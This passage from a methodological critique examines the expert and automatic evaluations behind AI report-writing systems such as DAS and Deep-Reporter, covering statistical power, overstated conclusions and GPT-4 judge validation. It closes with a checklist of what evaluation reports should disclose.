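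The abstract accurately reports the expert results as wins over two named systems. The conclusion cites the expert evaluation as evidence that DAS performs best among all the systems compared, but the experts compared DAS with only two of the eight other systems. Only automatic judges compared it with OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools. The expert results support only the claim that three AI researchers strongly preferred DAS to two other systems on topics chosen by DAS's developers.

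### Checking *Deep-Reporter*

*Deep-Reporter* presents a system that writes illustrated reports. Automatic judges scored it on 247 tasks, and the researchers used experts to check the automatic scores, not to compare systems. Three PhD-level experts rated 30 randomly sampled reports from 1 to 5 on eleven measures, and the researchers correlated the experts' average ratings with GPT-4's scores. They wanted to show that GPT-4's scores can replace expert judgement on reports like these.

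The April 2026 version explains this method but gives no correlations, no figure for agreement between the experts and no individual ratings. Readers therefore can't tell whether the automatic scores passed the check.

They can still work out what the check could have shown. With 30 independent reports, the check had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.49, but a judge needs a correlation of about 0.63 to be worth adding to expert ratings. An observed correlation of 0.6 would have had a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.79. The observed correlation would have had to be at least 0.81 for the whole interval to lie above 0.63.

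The paper also doesn't say which systems or tasks the 30 reports came from. The simplest baselines wrote about 2,000 tokens per report and the best versions of *Deep-Reporter* about 5,000. If the sample mixed the two, GPT-4 could agree closely with the experts just by recognising very weak reports. *DEER* had a better design for this purpose. Its experts specialised in each report's topic and rated three reports on each of 15 tasks. The researchers calculated correlations within each task, so differences in task difficulty couldn't raise them.

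Even a high correlation between GPT-4's ratings and experts' ratings would not fully validate *Deep-Reporter*'s main results. Those results are based on the share of tasks on which a system scores at least as well as a reference report, which GPT-4.1 drafted and experts edited. A high correlation doesn't show that experts would agree with GPT-4 about which reports meet that standard. Comparing experts with GPT-4 also doesn't test the scores for the use of images, which come from a different model, InternVL3.5.

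The paper's main claim is that *Deep-Reporter* substantially outperforms the baselines. With the same underlying model, it scored 27.2, compared with 15.6 for the stronger baseline and 5.2 for the simpler one. With 247 tasks, the margin of error on its 11.6-point lead over the stronger baseline is at most about 7 points. According to a checklist published with the paper, the results come from single runs, but luck in individual reports largely averages out over so many tasks. So the automatic judges do score *Deep-Reporter* higher, but the paper provides no evidence that experts would agree.

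### What a report must state

Many papers leave out even the number of raters, as the audit by Mei and colleagues found. To make these checks possible, a report on an evaluation should include:

- **The claim.** Which tasks and raters the conclusion covers, and how the evaluators chose or recruited those in the study.
- **The counts.** The number of systems, tasks, runs per task, ratings per report and raters in the pool, and how many reports each rater read.
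- **The procedure.** Who read which reports and in what order, how long they spent, what they knew about the source, and the exact question and scale.
- **The analysis.** The model formula or resampling method, the treatment of ties and missing ratings, and the comparisons chosen in advance.
- **The result.** The difference between systems with its interval, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, and each rater's own result if there are five or fewer.
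- **The individual ratings.** One row per rating, with the task, the system and an anonymous code that stays the same for each rater throughout. Without that code, nobody else can separate raters' lasting preferences from noise.
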